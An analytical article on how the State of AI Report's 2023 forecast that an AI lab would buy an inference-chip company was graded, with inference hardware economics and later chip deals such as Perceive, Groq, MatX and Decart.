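# The 2023 forecast that an AI lab would buy an inference chip company

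## What the 2023 report predicted and why

The State of AI Report is a free annual survey of artificial intelligence. Nathan Benaich, general partner of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, has published it since 2018 with a changing group of co-authors. Each edition is a long slide deck that covers research, industry, politics and safety, and ends with forecasts for the following twelve months. Perrigo (2023), in *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, called it "a popular bellwether for the AI industry".

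The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts. Its website says each forecast is meant to name an event, a threshold and a deadline, and to receive a verdict in the next edition. A scorecard lists the verdicts as YES, NO or ~, which means partial or undecided. Benaich and his coauthors also invest in AI companies, including some they write about, and disclose this at the end of the deck.

The sixth edition of *State of AI Report* (Benaich, 2023) came out on 12 October 2023 with ten forecasts. The last was that "a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquires an inference-focused AI chip company", and the reason given was significant growth in "inference workloads and costs". Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, whereas training is the earlier computation that produces the model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) on data. OpenAI, the company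 behind ChatGPT, was the obvious candidate for buyer. In a newsletter the same day, Air Street Press (2023) shortened the forecast to "Chip acquisitions". When the authors graded the forecast a year later, they widened "acquires" to "acquires or builds".

The original sentence, with the heading above it on the slide, contains five conditions.

| Condition | What would meet it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
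| Cause: growing inference costs | A buyer that wants to run its models more cheaply | A purchase for some other reason, such as a shortage of training chips |
| Buyer: a large AI company | OpenAI or a company of similar weight in AI | A small AI startup, or an investment fund |
| Event: an acquisition | A purchase that gives the buyer control of the company | A supply contract, a minority stake or a licence |
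| Target: an inference-focused chip company | A company whose chips mainly run models | A company that mainly sells chips for training |
| Deadline: twelve months | A deal by about 12 October 2024 | The same deal in 2025 |

The forecast neither defines a "large" AI company nor specifies whether a signed but uncompleted deal would count. "Inference-focused" is also hard to apply to a firm like Cerebras, a Californian startup that makes a chip the size of a silicon wafer. Benaich covered Cerebras in the same report for its part in training open-source models, but its hardware can also run models. The motive for the purchase is the hardest condition to check from outside, since a company rarely has a single reason for a takeover.

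### Why a chip can be specialised for inference

Training and inference put different loads on a chip. A training run processes huge quantities of data in parallel for weeks, with nobody waiting for the next result. Inference happens whenever a user sends a request, so its cost rises with use, and the answer has to start arriving within seconds.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides the work of answering a request into two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes all of the user's text at once, which resembles training and keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. During decode, the model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and it does very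 little arithmetic with each parameter before it needs the next.

Decode speed therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. If a model occupies 70 gigabytes and a chip can read 3.5 terabytes a second, one pass through the parameters takes 70 / 3,500 of a second, or 20 milliseconds. A single user can then get at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. But chip development has favoured arithmetic. According to Ma and Patterson, the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the standard chips for AI, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 at one level of precision, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

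The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip serves many users together and fetches each parameter once for all of them. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, calculate how many users it takes to keep the chip's arithmetic units fully occupied. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 591 operations in the time it needs to read one byte, while decoding for one user requires about four operations per byte when the parameters are stored in a compressed four-bit format. Dividing 591 by 4 gives roughly 148 simultaneous users. Yuan and Long are promoting a rival chip from the company Skymizer, so their cost comparisons deserve some caution, but this ratio follows from published specifications.

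Batching increases latency, the time a user waits. Yuan and Long estimate that a server with eight H100s, running the large open model DeepSeek-R1, produces a million tokens for about $21 when it serves sixteen users at 17 tokens a second each. With a hundred users the cost falls to $9.41, but each user gets only 6 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. The server must also keep a running record of each user's conversation in memory, which limits the batch size. Only an operator with millions of customers can fill large clusters of GPUs and avoid much of this problem.

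A chip designed only for decode can therefore leave out much of what makes a GPU expensive. In a simulation in *SPAD* (2025), an H100 with half its processing cores took only 22% longer to generate tokens. The space and power those cores would have used can go to memory, or the chip can be smaller and cheaper. Inference also works with less precise numbers, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the benefits of building for them as lower memory use, lower bandwidth needs and less energy per operation. Power use adds to the running cost and limits how many chips a data centre can hold.

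None of this guaranteed that the startups of 2023 had a cheaper product. Two of the best known, Groq and Cerebras, had tried to get around the bandwidth problem by keeping the model in fast memory on the chip. This gives very quick answers, but the memory takes up a lot of silicon. A Groq chip holds 230 megabytes, and Yuan and Long estimate that it would take about 1,700 chips just to hold DeepSeek-R1. Ma and Patterson consider the approach insufficient for large language models and note that both companies later had to add external memory. Unlike a GPU, a specialised chip may also end up unsuited to the workload if model architectures change.

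### The argument behind the forecast

Benaich and the co-authors gave no reasoning alongside the forecast, but its wording and the rest of the deck suggest the following argument. As more people use AI models, the cost of serving those models comes to dominate an AI company's spending on computing. A specialised chip would do that work for less money than a GPU. A company that owns the chip's design keeps the saving, whereas one that rents GPUs pays the profit margins of the chipmaker and the cloud provider. Designing a chip from scratch takes years, so the company buys a startup that already has one.

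The deck gives good evidence that use was growing. Benaich described ChatGPT as one of the fastest-growing internet products and showed OpenAI's revenue running ahead of its targets, but left the question "And at what cost?" open. Growth continued, and *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes inference as "becoming a vast business". However, the same edition cites an estimate that the inference cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about thirteen-fold a year since 2023, so spending rises only if demand grows faster than prices fall.

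The 2023 deck assumes that inference would dominate spending but gives no figures to support this, and its pages on computing power mostly count GPU clusters for training. Later figures do not support the assumption for the period of the forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts OpenAI's spending in 2024 at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference, which makes inference about 31% of the total. By 2025, OpenAI's computing power was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent about $4.1 billion on training that year and $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that a developer can improve results by spending more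 on either, and so tends to keep the two at a similar scale, which may be why neither dominates the budget.

The forecast can do without this assumption, however. Its wording requires only that inference costs "grow significantly", and whether a chip pays for itself depends on the size of the inference bill in dollars, whatever its share of the budget. A simple sum shows this. Let D be the cost of designing the chip and s the fraction that it saves on each dollar of inference spending. The design pays for itself once the spending that moves to the new chip reaches

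D / s.

With a design cost of $500 million and a saving of 30%, the threshold is $500 million / 0.30, or about $1.67 billion over the life of the chip. The design cost is an estimate from *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, a February 2025 Reuters story carried by The Edge Malaysia. Industry sources in the story said that one version of a chip in an ambitious programme could cost that much. The 30% is only an illustration, and must be the saving left after the company has paid to manufacture, install and power the chips.

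OpenAI's inference bill for 2024 alone was slightly above that threshold, but the threshold is sensitive to both the design cost and the saving rate. According to ETCentric's *OpenAI In-House Chip Could Be Ready for Testing This Year*, which quotes the same Reuters story, software and peripherals could double the cost, which would raise the threshold to $3.33 billion. If the saving were 10% instead of 30%, recovering the original $500 million would take $5 billion of inference spending. An acquisition also adds its price to D. At a 30% saving, each $1 billion paid for a startup requires another $3.33 billion of inference spending to earn it back, unless the startup's finished work reduces the design cost by a similar amount. Owning a chip design was therefore plausible on cost grounds in 2023 for a company of OpenAI's size and growth, but the case for paying a large sum to get one was weaker.

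The deck gives one example to support its claim that specialised hardware beats the GPU. Under the title "More hyperscalers develop their own inference hardware", Benaich described MTIA, Meta's first in-house accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models). Hyperscalers are the largest operators of data centres. Meta built MTIA because its models were growing and inference on GPUs was slow, which were also the reasons given in the forecast. But MTIA ran recommendation models, which choose what to show a user and are a different workload from a chatbot. The deck also reports, on a slide about memory, that speculative decoding, a software technique for producing several tokens at a time, made inference two to three times faster for some models. This weakens the case for a new chip, because faster inference on existing GPUs leaves less cost for the chip to cut, but the deck does not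 connect it to the forecast.

The 2023 report does not compare the cost of owning a chip design with the cost of renting. That comparison is less simple for an AI lab than for Meta, which has its own data centres to put chips in. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned very little of its computing hardware in 2024, so it would have needed a cloud provider willing to install its chip, or a large building programme.

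### The chip market in October 2023

Nvidia dominated the market at the time. Benaich reported record data-centre revenue of $10.32 billion for its second quarter, up 171% in a year, and a market value of $1.1 trillion. AI research papers mentioned Nvidia's chips 19 times as often as all alternatives combined. Chips were also scarce and expensive. Lambda, a cloud company, put H100s worth at least $100 million up for rent and sold out in just over an hour.

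OpenAI's interest in chips was public knowledge by the time the forecast appeared. Six days earlier, Reuters' *ChatGPT-owner OpenAI is exploring making its own AI chips* (2023) had described internal discussions, dating from at least 2022, of options that included designing a chip, working more closely with Nvidia and other chipmakers, and finding more suppliers. OpenAI had gone as far as due diligence, the inspection before a purchase, on a company that Reuters could not identify. It had not decided to go ahead. The forecast closely matches this story in using OpenAI as its example and predicting an acquisition, although the slide cites no source.

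Reuters also gave a reason to buy a chip company, which the deck does not. An acquisition could speed up development of a custom chip, as Amazon's 2015 purchase of the chip designer Annapurna Labs had done for Amazon. But Reuters expected a custom chip to take several years with or without an acquisition, and said the effort could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Meta had scrapped some of its earlier chips. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, was developing a chip that OpenAI was already testing. Because Microsoft might soon have a chip to offer, OpenAI had less need to buy a chip company.

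The motives in the story only partly match the forecast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained of a shortage of GPUs and the "eye-watering" cost of running them. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated the cost at about 4 cents a query and calculated that if ChatGPT reached a tenth of the scale of Google search, it would need $48.1 billion of GPUs at the start and about $16 billion of chips a year after that. The $1.67 billion threshold is less than six weeks' spending at $16 billion a year. But the shortage was just as pressing, and it affected training too. As late as October 2024, demand was greater for training chips than for inference chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI to design "inference AI" chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (2024). A company could easily have bought a chip startup in 2023 mainly to secure its supply rather than to reduce inference costs.

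The State of AI Report's earlier forecasts about AI chip startups gave reason to doubt this one. In 2021 it predicted that a large technology or semiconductor company would buy at least one of Graphcore, Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq or Mythic, all makers of AI chips. Its *AI predictions for 2027* page, which lists every past forecast, counts that as a miss. In 2022 it predicted that Nvidia's dominance would force a prominent chip startup to close or to sell for less than half its last valuation. The 2023 deck graded that prediction NO, noting "markdowns, but no major shutdowns or depressed acquisitions". Lower valuations made the startups cheaper to buy, but few of them had to sell. Cerebras, for example, had just signed a deal with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, for up to $900 million of its systems.

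Chip takeovers were also slow and prone to fail. The deck listed two that governments had stopped: Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, and Intel's $5.4 billion bid for the manufacturer Tower Semiconductor, which China had blocked that August. The comparison is imperfect, because both deals were far larger than the purchase of a startup would have been and the buyers were chipmakers. Still, these cases suggest that twelve months was a short time to find a willing seller, agree on a price and complete the deal.

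## How the forecast was graded in 2024

The next edition came out on 10 October 2024, two days before the forecast's deadline, and Benaich graded the forecast YES. The scorecard used the widened wording, "acquires or builds". The evidence was that Sam Altman "is reportedly raising huge sums of money to do this", and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft "continue to build and improve their owned AI silicon", neither of which is an acquisition.

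### The changed wording

Of the ten forecasts from 2023, only the chip forecast was reworded on the scorecard in a way that gave it another way to succeed. Eight of the others appear word for word. In the ninth, about stock market listings, Benaich replaced the example of Databricks, a data company, with DBRX, the name of its AI model, which doesn't change what would count as success.

The State of AI Report's online list of past forecasts still counts this one as a hit, and adds in brackets that the 2024 deck "broadened" the wording. Neither the list nor the letter that launched the 2024 edition (Air Street Press, 2024) gives a reason for the change. In the letter, the authors wrote only that they had overestimated how quickly some research would succeed and had done better on industry and policy.

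The change breaks the report's own rules. The State of AI Report promises that the original wording "is never edited after publication". On the web page for *State of AI Report 2024*, Benaich (2024) recommends keeping the original thresholds so that nobody can substitute "a broader claim that is easier to satisfy after the fact". On the web page for *State of AI Report 2023*, Benaich (2023) warns against "rounding a nearby event into a complete success". The 2023 deck still contains the original sentence, though, so readers can compare the two.

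### Purchases before the deadline

The scorecard lists no purchase that would count as a YES under the original wording, but Amazon had completed one that comes close. On 2 October it bought substantially all the assets of Perceive, a Californian chip company, for $80 million in cash, according to the *Form 8-K* (2024) that Perceive's parent company, Xperi, filed with the US financial regulator. GeekWire reported that Amazon expected most of Perceive's 44 employees to join.

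The deal meets most of the forecast's conditions. Amazon must count as a large AI company, since the scorecard uses it as an example. The target, Perceive, worked on inference. Advanced Television's *Amazon acquire’s Xperi’s Perceive for $80m* (2024) describes it as "focused on edge inference hardware and software technologies". Edge inference means running a model on the user's device, such as a smart speaker, instead of in a data centre. Amazon bought assets rather than shares, so Xperi kept the legal company, but Amazon gained control of the business, which is what matters in an acquisition.

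Amazon's motive is the weak point in the case for counting its purchase of Perceive. AI companies pay for inference mostly in data centres, but Amazon bought Perceive through the division responsible for Alexa and Fire TV, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the aim was to bring large language models to edge devices. Amazon's cloud division was developing its own data-centre chips separately. Running models on customers' devices saves data-centre time, so the purchase might have reduced Amazon's inference bill, but Amazon did not give that as a reason. A generous grader could still award a YES for Perceive alone by reading "as inference workloads and costs grow" as background to the forecast rather than the cause of the purchase, which would have been a better argument than either of the two on the scorecard.

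A larger deal, the purchase of Graphcore by SoftBank in July 2024, fits the forecast less well. Graphcore was a British maker of AI chips, and SoftBank is a Japanese investment group. Toon (2024) announced in *Graphcore joins SoftBank Group to build next generation of AI compute* that the company would become a wholly owned subsidiary. *SoftBank acquires UK chipmaker Graphcore to focus on AI* (Silicon Republic, 2024) gives a reported price of $500 million to $600 million. The deal was a full acquisition within the deadline, but SoftBank was an investor, not a company with a large bill for running its own models, and the announced purpose was AI computing in general. The purchase is a better match for the 2021 forecast, which named Graphcore as a possible target, but it came almost two years after that forecast's deadline.

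Air Street Press called the market for mergers and stock market listings in 2024 "frigid" and pointed to the rise of the "pseudo acquisition", in which a buyer licenses a startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Amazon did this in June 2024 with Adept, a startup that built AI agents.

### Altman's chip fundraising

With "builds" added, the grade depends partly on what Altman was raising money for, and that plan, which started as a chip company, changed a good deal over the year. Two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East for a new chip* (2023) carried a Bloomberg report that he had spent the previous weeks seeking billions of dollars for a venture code-named Tigris. The venture would make chips similar to Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), compete with Nvidia on price and reduce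 the cost of running ChatGPT. The forecast was based on very similar reasoning. But Altman had not yet formed the company and was still in early talks with investors.

It was also uncertain whether Tigris would focus on inference. Silicon UK reported that the New York Times had described a plan for chips to train models. Data Center Dynamics' *Before he was fired, OpenAI's Altman sought billions for AI chip venture* said it was unclear whether the chips would be for training, inference or both, and how involved OpenAI would be.

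By January 2024 Altman was back at OpenAI. Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* that he now wanted to finance a worldwide network of chip plants, and that talks with the Abu Dhabi group G42 alone had involved $8 billion to $10 billion. His concern was now supply, because he expected a chip shortage towards the end of the decade. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them, which is far cheaper than building a plant, since a single advanced one can cost tens of billions of dollars. A chip plant can also make training chips just as well as inference chips.

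In February, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking a much larger sum, $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one-upmanship* (2024) noted that this was far more than the size of the whole semiconductor industry. OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would build the plants together. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman seeking $7 trillion to solve the global chip shortage*, the Journal also reported that the money was not for OpenAI, which would be only a "significant customer", and that the fundraising could take years. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips* said the Journal wrote of "significant obstacles".

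The plan therefore matched the forecast less closely by the time of the grading. The November 2023 version would have satisfied "builds" if Altman had founded the company and it had focused on inference. The later version was a manufacturing project in which OpenAI would buy chips. None of these reports describes a completed fundraising or an operating company, and talks with investors are at most preparation for building something. The chip design that OpenAI developed with Broadcom would become much better evidence for "builds", but the scorecard does not mention it.

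### In-house chips that already existed

The other evidence was that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were building chips. Read literally, the new wording requires someone to build a chip company, which these four were not doing. If "builds" covers any in-house inference chip, the condition was already true when the forecast appeared. In the same 2023 deck, Benaich had cited Meta's chip and counted Google's TPUs among the alternatives to Nvidia, and Amazon had been developing its own AI chips for years. The scorecard's phrase "continue to build" also implies that this work was already under way.

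A forecast that is already true when someone makes it carries no information. Information theory has a simple measure for this: if an event had probability *p* beforehand, learning that it happened conveys

log₂(1/*p*) bits.

The State of AI Report says it avoids safe predictions because they "would score well and say nothing", and adds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Similarly, in information theory, an event that was certain to happen conveys no information, while one that had a one-in-four chance conveys two bits.

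### Strict and lenient grades

The forecast arguably deserves some leniency. It correctly identified the pressure created by the cost of running models, and Altman's first plan was partly a response to that pressure. It was also right that AI companies wanted more control over their chips. It named OpenAI, whose chief executive was trying to fund a chip company that autumn. Someone who read the forecast in 2023 would have had a fair idea of where the industry was heading.

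The State of AI Report defines a partial (~) as a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition", for example because the event was the wrong size or the right trend came through the wrong actor. The chip forecast earns a ~ on a lenient reading, if the acquisition of Perceive is treated as an event of the wrong size. But NO is the better grade under the original wording, because no large AI company had bought a chip company to make its inference cheaper.

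Benaich was stricter elsewhere on the same slide. One forecast required a major stock market listing by an AI company. Cerebras had filed to go public but had not yet listed, so Benaich graded the forecast ~. A filing is a formal public step, whereas the reports about Altman relied on unnamed people describing private talks, so by the same standard the chip forecast would get ~ at most. Another forecast said financial institutions would launch funds to lend money for GPUs. There were rumours of investors offering GPUs in exchange for shares, but nobody had used debt, so Benaich graded it NO.

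The forecast about AI-generated music was graded more leniently. It required a song in the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or in Spotify's Top Hits 2024. The evidence was a song that reached number 27 in Germany and a claim that another, "Heart on My Sleeve", had met the condition the year before. The German result misses the threshold, and an event from before the forecast cannot confirm it. The grade was still YES, so the chip forecast was not the only one graded generously.

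The published scorecard has five YES grades, two partials and three NOs. Changing only the chip forecast gives these results:

| Grade for the chip forecast | YES | ~ | NO | Full hits | With half credit for ~ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES, as published | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| ~, the lenient grade | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40% | 55% |
| NO, under the original wording | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% | 50% |

The verdict on the chip forecast hardly affects the overall record of 69 graded forecasts, but it does affect the hardware score. In an analysis from July 2026, the State of AI Report counted three hits, one partial and four misses in that category, or 44% with half credit for the partial. If the chip forecast were graded NO, the figure would fall to 31%. The other two hardware hits predicted that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of Arm and that its challengers would not dent its market position, so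 the chip forecast is the only hardware hit that predicted a new event. The State of AI Report says that its failures in the weaker categories usually come from "specificity about transactions", and the original chip forecast predicted a specific transaction.

State of AI Report gives the forecast little prominence today. *The Calls We Got Right* presents eleven of its strongest predictions, including one graded only partial, but leaves out the chip forecast. It also leaves out many other correct predictions, so the omission is weak evidence about whether State of AI Report still stands by the grade.

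### The Manifold market

The changed wording also affected a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. A user had based the market, *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip*, on the original sentence. It stood at 31% in a copy stored in September 2024. Under its rules, the market would resolve according to the grade in the 2024 report, so the price combined the chance of an acquisition with the chance that Benaich would award a YES for something else.

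Once the scorecard was out, the market should have resolved YES under its rules but NO under its title, unless Perceive counted. Under those rules, a trader who had correctly expected no AI company to buy a chipmaker for cheaper inference would lose because of two words written after the market opened.

The same Manifold page shows a broader market on whether OpenAI would fund, start or buy an AI chip company in 2024. Its price was also 31%, seven months after the reports that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars. Play-money prices are rough evidence, but if traders had thought his fundraising already counted as starting a chip company, the price should have been close to 100%.

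## Which chip companies AI firms tried to buy

The best-documented attempt by an AI lab to buy a chip startup was Anthropic's, not OpenAI's, and it came almost two years after the forecast's deadline. *Anthropic in talks with chip start up MatX* (Cherney and Hu, Reuters, 27 August 2026) reported that Anthropic had discussed buying MatX for roughly $7 billion, according to two people briefed on the matter. Another person said the talks had since turned into a discussion about a partnership. Cherney and Hu could not find out why the purchase talks had ended. Anthropic declined to comment, and MatX did not respond.

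### What MatX makes

Reiner Pope and Mike Gunter founded MatX in 2023 after working on Google's TPUs, Pope on the software and Gunter on the hardware. The company raised $500 million in February 2026 and said it was valued at several billion dollars, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026). By August it was seeking more money at a valuation of about $4 billion, so the price Anthropic discussed was roughly 75% higher.

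MatX did not yet have a chip on the market. In February it hoped to send a finished design to the factory (tape-out) within a year. It planned to ship in volume from 2027, according to TNW's *Anthropic planned a $7bn takeover of chip startup MatX, then walked away*.

If Anthropic had bought MatX outright, the deal would have met the forecast's conditions on the buyer and the type of deal. It is less clear whether MatX counts as an inference chip company. Cherney and Hu describe its chip as useful for training, and they take the talks as a sign that Anthropic may want a training chip, whereas OpenAI and other startups were working on inference. TNW also describes MatX's processors as "aimed squarely at large language model training".

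SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup MatX raises $500M to speed up large language models* (2026) describes MatX's planned chip, the MatX One, as designed for both training and inference. It will keep most of a model's parameters in SRAM, the fast on-chip memory that Groq and Cerebras also use, and the running record of each conversation in a slower, larger memory beside it. This suits decode, which depends on fast memory. Pope also promised low latency, which matters mainly in inference.

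The MatX One is built for both training and inference, so "training chip" is too narrow a label and "inference-focused" is inaccurate too. It competes with GPUs at both jobs, while the forecast was about a company that specialised in inference. Even if Anthropic had bought MatX, a strict grader would probably have marked the target as a miss.

Cherney and Hu's sources mentioned lower costs as a motive, but only over the longer term. The more immediate aims were to speed up Anthropic's own chip design and to depend less on Nvidia, which expected its processors to stay in short supply through 2027.

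### Whether MatX was worth $7 billion

The break-even sum from the 2023 forecast's cost argument divides the outlay by the fraction saved on each dollar of computing. At a saving of 30%, a $7 billion purchase pays for itself once

$7 billion / 0.30 ≈ $23.3 billion

of spending has moved to the new chip. At a saving of 10%, the threshold is $70 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's inference spending in 2025 was $2.7 billion, and at that rate even the lower threshold would take nearly nine years to reach.

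But Anthropic's spending grew enormously in 2026. Cherney and Hu report that it agreed to pay SpaceX alone $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. The $23.3 billion price equals less than nineteen months of those payments. The comparison is rough, because the SpaceX contract covers computing of every kind and runs until May 2029, so Anthropic could not simply redirect the money. Still, an AI lab could now at least argue for a price that none could have justified in 2023.

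The calculation overstates the cost in one respect, because it treats the whole $7 billion as spent. Anthropic would have owned MatX, which investors were considering funding at a $4 billion valuation. If it could have resold MatX for that amount, the purchase would have cost only the $3 billion premium, and the threshold would have been $10 billion. That resale price is optimistic, because a chip startup loses much of its value if its engineers leave or it stops selling to anyone except its owner. The calculation also omits the cost of finishing the chip, which Cherney and Hu put at hundreds of millions of dollars for a single generation.

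A purchase also saves time and brings a design team that can produce later chips. The time saved each year is worth the percentage saving from the chip multiplied by the yearly spending it could take over. With a 30% saving on $15 billion a year, the cost of the SpaceX contract, having the chip a year earlier is worth $4.5 billion. On those figures, a purchase that brought the chip forward by about nineteen months would have covered the entire price.

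Cherney and Hu say developing a workable chip takes a year or longer. Buying MatX probably wouldn't have saved Anthropic that much time, because MatX's own chip was still some way from volume production. Anthropic was also hiring experienced chip designers, so the purchase might have saved it only some months. TNW adds that Anthropic would have had to absorb a new company while trying to get chips into data centres, whereas a supply agreement would provide the chips without a merger. By this reasoning, a partnership could have given Anthropic much of the benefit for far less money, but nobody involved has said that this was why the talks changed.

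### Decart and the purchase of efficiency

Two weeks before the MatX story, Fortune (2026) published a report that Anthropic was in talks to buy another startup, Decart, for $6 billion. Those talks also failed. Bloomberg reported on 8 September that Anthropic had decided against the purchase after completing due diligence, though the two companies might still work together.

Decart is best known for world models, which simulate the physical world. It also makes software that gets more work out of existing chips in both training and inference, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Walks Away From ₹52,800 Crore Deal To Acquire Decart AI*. Anthropic was interested in this software because it hoped to serve more demand with the computing power it already had. TNW's *Anthropic has walked away from its $6bn Decart deal, Bloomberg reports* calls the proposed acquisition "a deal about the cost of serving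 customers".

Decart fits the forecast's reasoning better than MatX does, because the motive for buying it is almost exactly the one Benaich gave. It fits the wording less well, because it writes software for other firms' chips and is not a chip company. The forecast would have deserved partial credit at most, and only if Anthropic had bought Decart before the deadline.

Software like Decart's can cut inference costs on chips that are already installed, with no tape-out and no wait for a factory. If it raises a chip's output by a fraction *g*, the cost of each answer falls by *g* / (1 + *g*), so 25% more output means a 20% saving. At that rate, Anthropic would have earned back $6 billion after running inference that would have cost $30 billion at the old prices. The advantage may not last, because other researchers keep finding ways to speed up inference and often publish them.

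The $6 billion price was high for both Anthropic and Decart. It was about 50% above Decart's valuation of almost $4 billion in May, four months earlier, and 15 times the $400 million cost of Anthropic's largest known purchase until then. Colliander (2026), in *Anthropic hoppar av miljardaffären med startup*, notes that it is unclear from the reporting whether the price or something found in due diligence ended the talks.

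### Chipmakers as rival buyers

Chipmakers were quicker to make deals for inference startups. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license inference technology from Groq for a reported $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Groq, one of the clearest examples of an inference-focused chip company, had been one of the five possible targets in the State of AI Report's 2021 forecast. Nvidia unveiled a Groq-branded inference chip three months after the agreement.

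Accounts differ on what Nvidia bought from Groq. The deal is usually classed as a licence-and-hire deal, the kind of "pseudo acquisition" that Air Street Press described in 2024, but Startups Magazine's *NVIDIA acquires Groq assets* describes a $20 billion purchase of assets. The difference affects the forecast's grade because buying a startup's assets can give the buyer control, as it did for Amazon with Perceive, while a licence leaves the startup with its owners. But even a full acquisition would not fulfil the forecast, because Nvidia sells chips to companies with large inference bills and wanted Groq's technology to sell them more.

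AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed on 6 August 2026 to buy Taalas, a Toronto startup, for an undisclosed sum. Taalas builds a model's parameters into the chip's transistors, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. SiliconANGLE reports that Taalas's first test chip ran a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, at close to 17,000 tokens a second. Taalas claimed that this was 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 at a tenth of the power. But each chip can run only the model it was made for, although Taalas says it can prepare a chip for a new model in about two months.

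An AI lab might have been better suited than AMD to own Taalas. A lab knows which model it intends to serve and could plan a chip around it without giving the parameters to an outside company. But labs replace their models often, and Taalas aimed its second chip at models of about 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

Chipmakers can also afford to pay more for the same startup. An AI lab recoups the price only through savings on its own computing, whereas Nvidia or AMD can sell the chip to every lab and cloud provider. The chipmaker should usually win the bidding for a design that works well for many customers. A lab has the advantage only if the chip suits its own models unusually well, or if it badly needs to keep the chip away from competitors.

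### Meta and OpenAI

Meta fits the forecast's description of a buyer better than either chipmaker does, because it runs AI models for its own users and already designs chips for that purpose. According to press reports, Meta made an offer for FuriosaAI, a South Korean maker of inference chips that would have closely matched the forecast's target, but FuriosaAI turned it down. Meta then reportedly agreed to buy Rivos, a Californian startup. Rivos is a less certain match because it worked on general-purpose processors as well as AI accelerators. If Rivos counts as focused on inference, the forecast arguably came true late, with Meta as the buyer instead of OpenAI.

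OpenAI, the forecast's own example, showed an early interest in buying Cerebras but later became its customer instead.

### Why so few deals succeed

Growth in inference was supposed to make AI companies buy chip startups, but it has also made the startups expensive. SoftBank reportedly paid $500 million to $600 million for Graphcore in 2024. In July 2026 investors valued SambaNova, another startup on the 2021 list, at $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*). Etched, which also makes inference chips, was valued at $10.3 billion on 23 July (Reuters, 2026, *AI chip startup Etched raises $300 million at $10.3 billion valuation*) and at $21 billion less than four weeks later (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*). If Etched's chips cut computing costs by 30%, a buyer paying $21 billion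 for the company would need to move $70 billion of computing to them to recover the price.

Analysts, founders and investors told Fortune (2026) that the Groq deal strengthened the valuations of similar companies and made them more attractive to buyers. Karl Freund, an analyst at Cambrian-AI Research, expected d-Matrix, a Microsoft-backed startup then valued at $2 billion, to raise its next round at a much higher valuation.

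Price cannot be the whole explanation, because the buyers have grown even faster than the startups. Cherney and Hu report that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion in its stock market listing, and MatX's $7 billion price is about a third of one percent of that. A company of that size can afford MatX, but it also has cheaper ways to get chips.

Startups have their own reasons to refuse. Investors are offering billions, so a founder who believes in the product can stay independent and sell to every AI company, as FuriosaAI chose to do. TNW makes the same point about MatX, whose backers presumably did not invest so that it could become one customer's internal department. New forms of finance also help startups stay independent. The Information's *Coatue, MatX in Talks on New Multibillion Chip-Financing Venture* describes talks between MatX and the investment firm Coatue about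 a joint venture, part of a wider search for ways around shortages of money and hardware.

Anthropic's planned listing may have been a further obstacle. Anthropic had filed confidentially on 1 June, so both sets of talks took place while it was preparing to open its accounts to new shareholders. TNW argues that a large premium for Decart, weeks before a listing, would have been "a harder line to defend to incoming shareholders", even though Decart's software was expected to reduce costs. Neither company has confirmed this. If TNW is right, the obstacle would matter less once the listing was complete.

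The table shows how well each of the seven cases meets the forecast's conditions on buyer, event and target, leaving aside the deadline and the motive. None clearly meets all three. Amazon's $80 million purchase of Perceive in 2024 came closer to meeting them than any of the multibillion-dollar deals.

| Case | Large AI company as buyer? | Acquisition? | Inference-focused chip company? |
|---|---|---|---|
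| Anthropic and MatX, 2026, about $7 billion | Yes | No, talks turned to a partnership | Doubtful, chip for training and inference |
| Anthropic and Decart, 2026, about $6 billion | Yes | No, Anthropic withdrew | No, software |
| Nvidia and Groq, 2025, reported $20 billion | No, chipmaker | No, if a licence | Yes |
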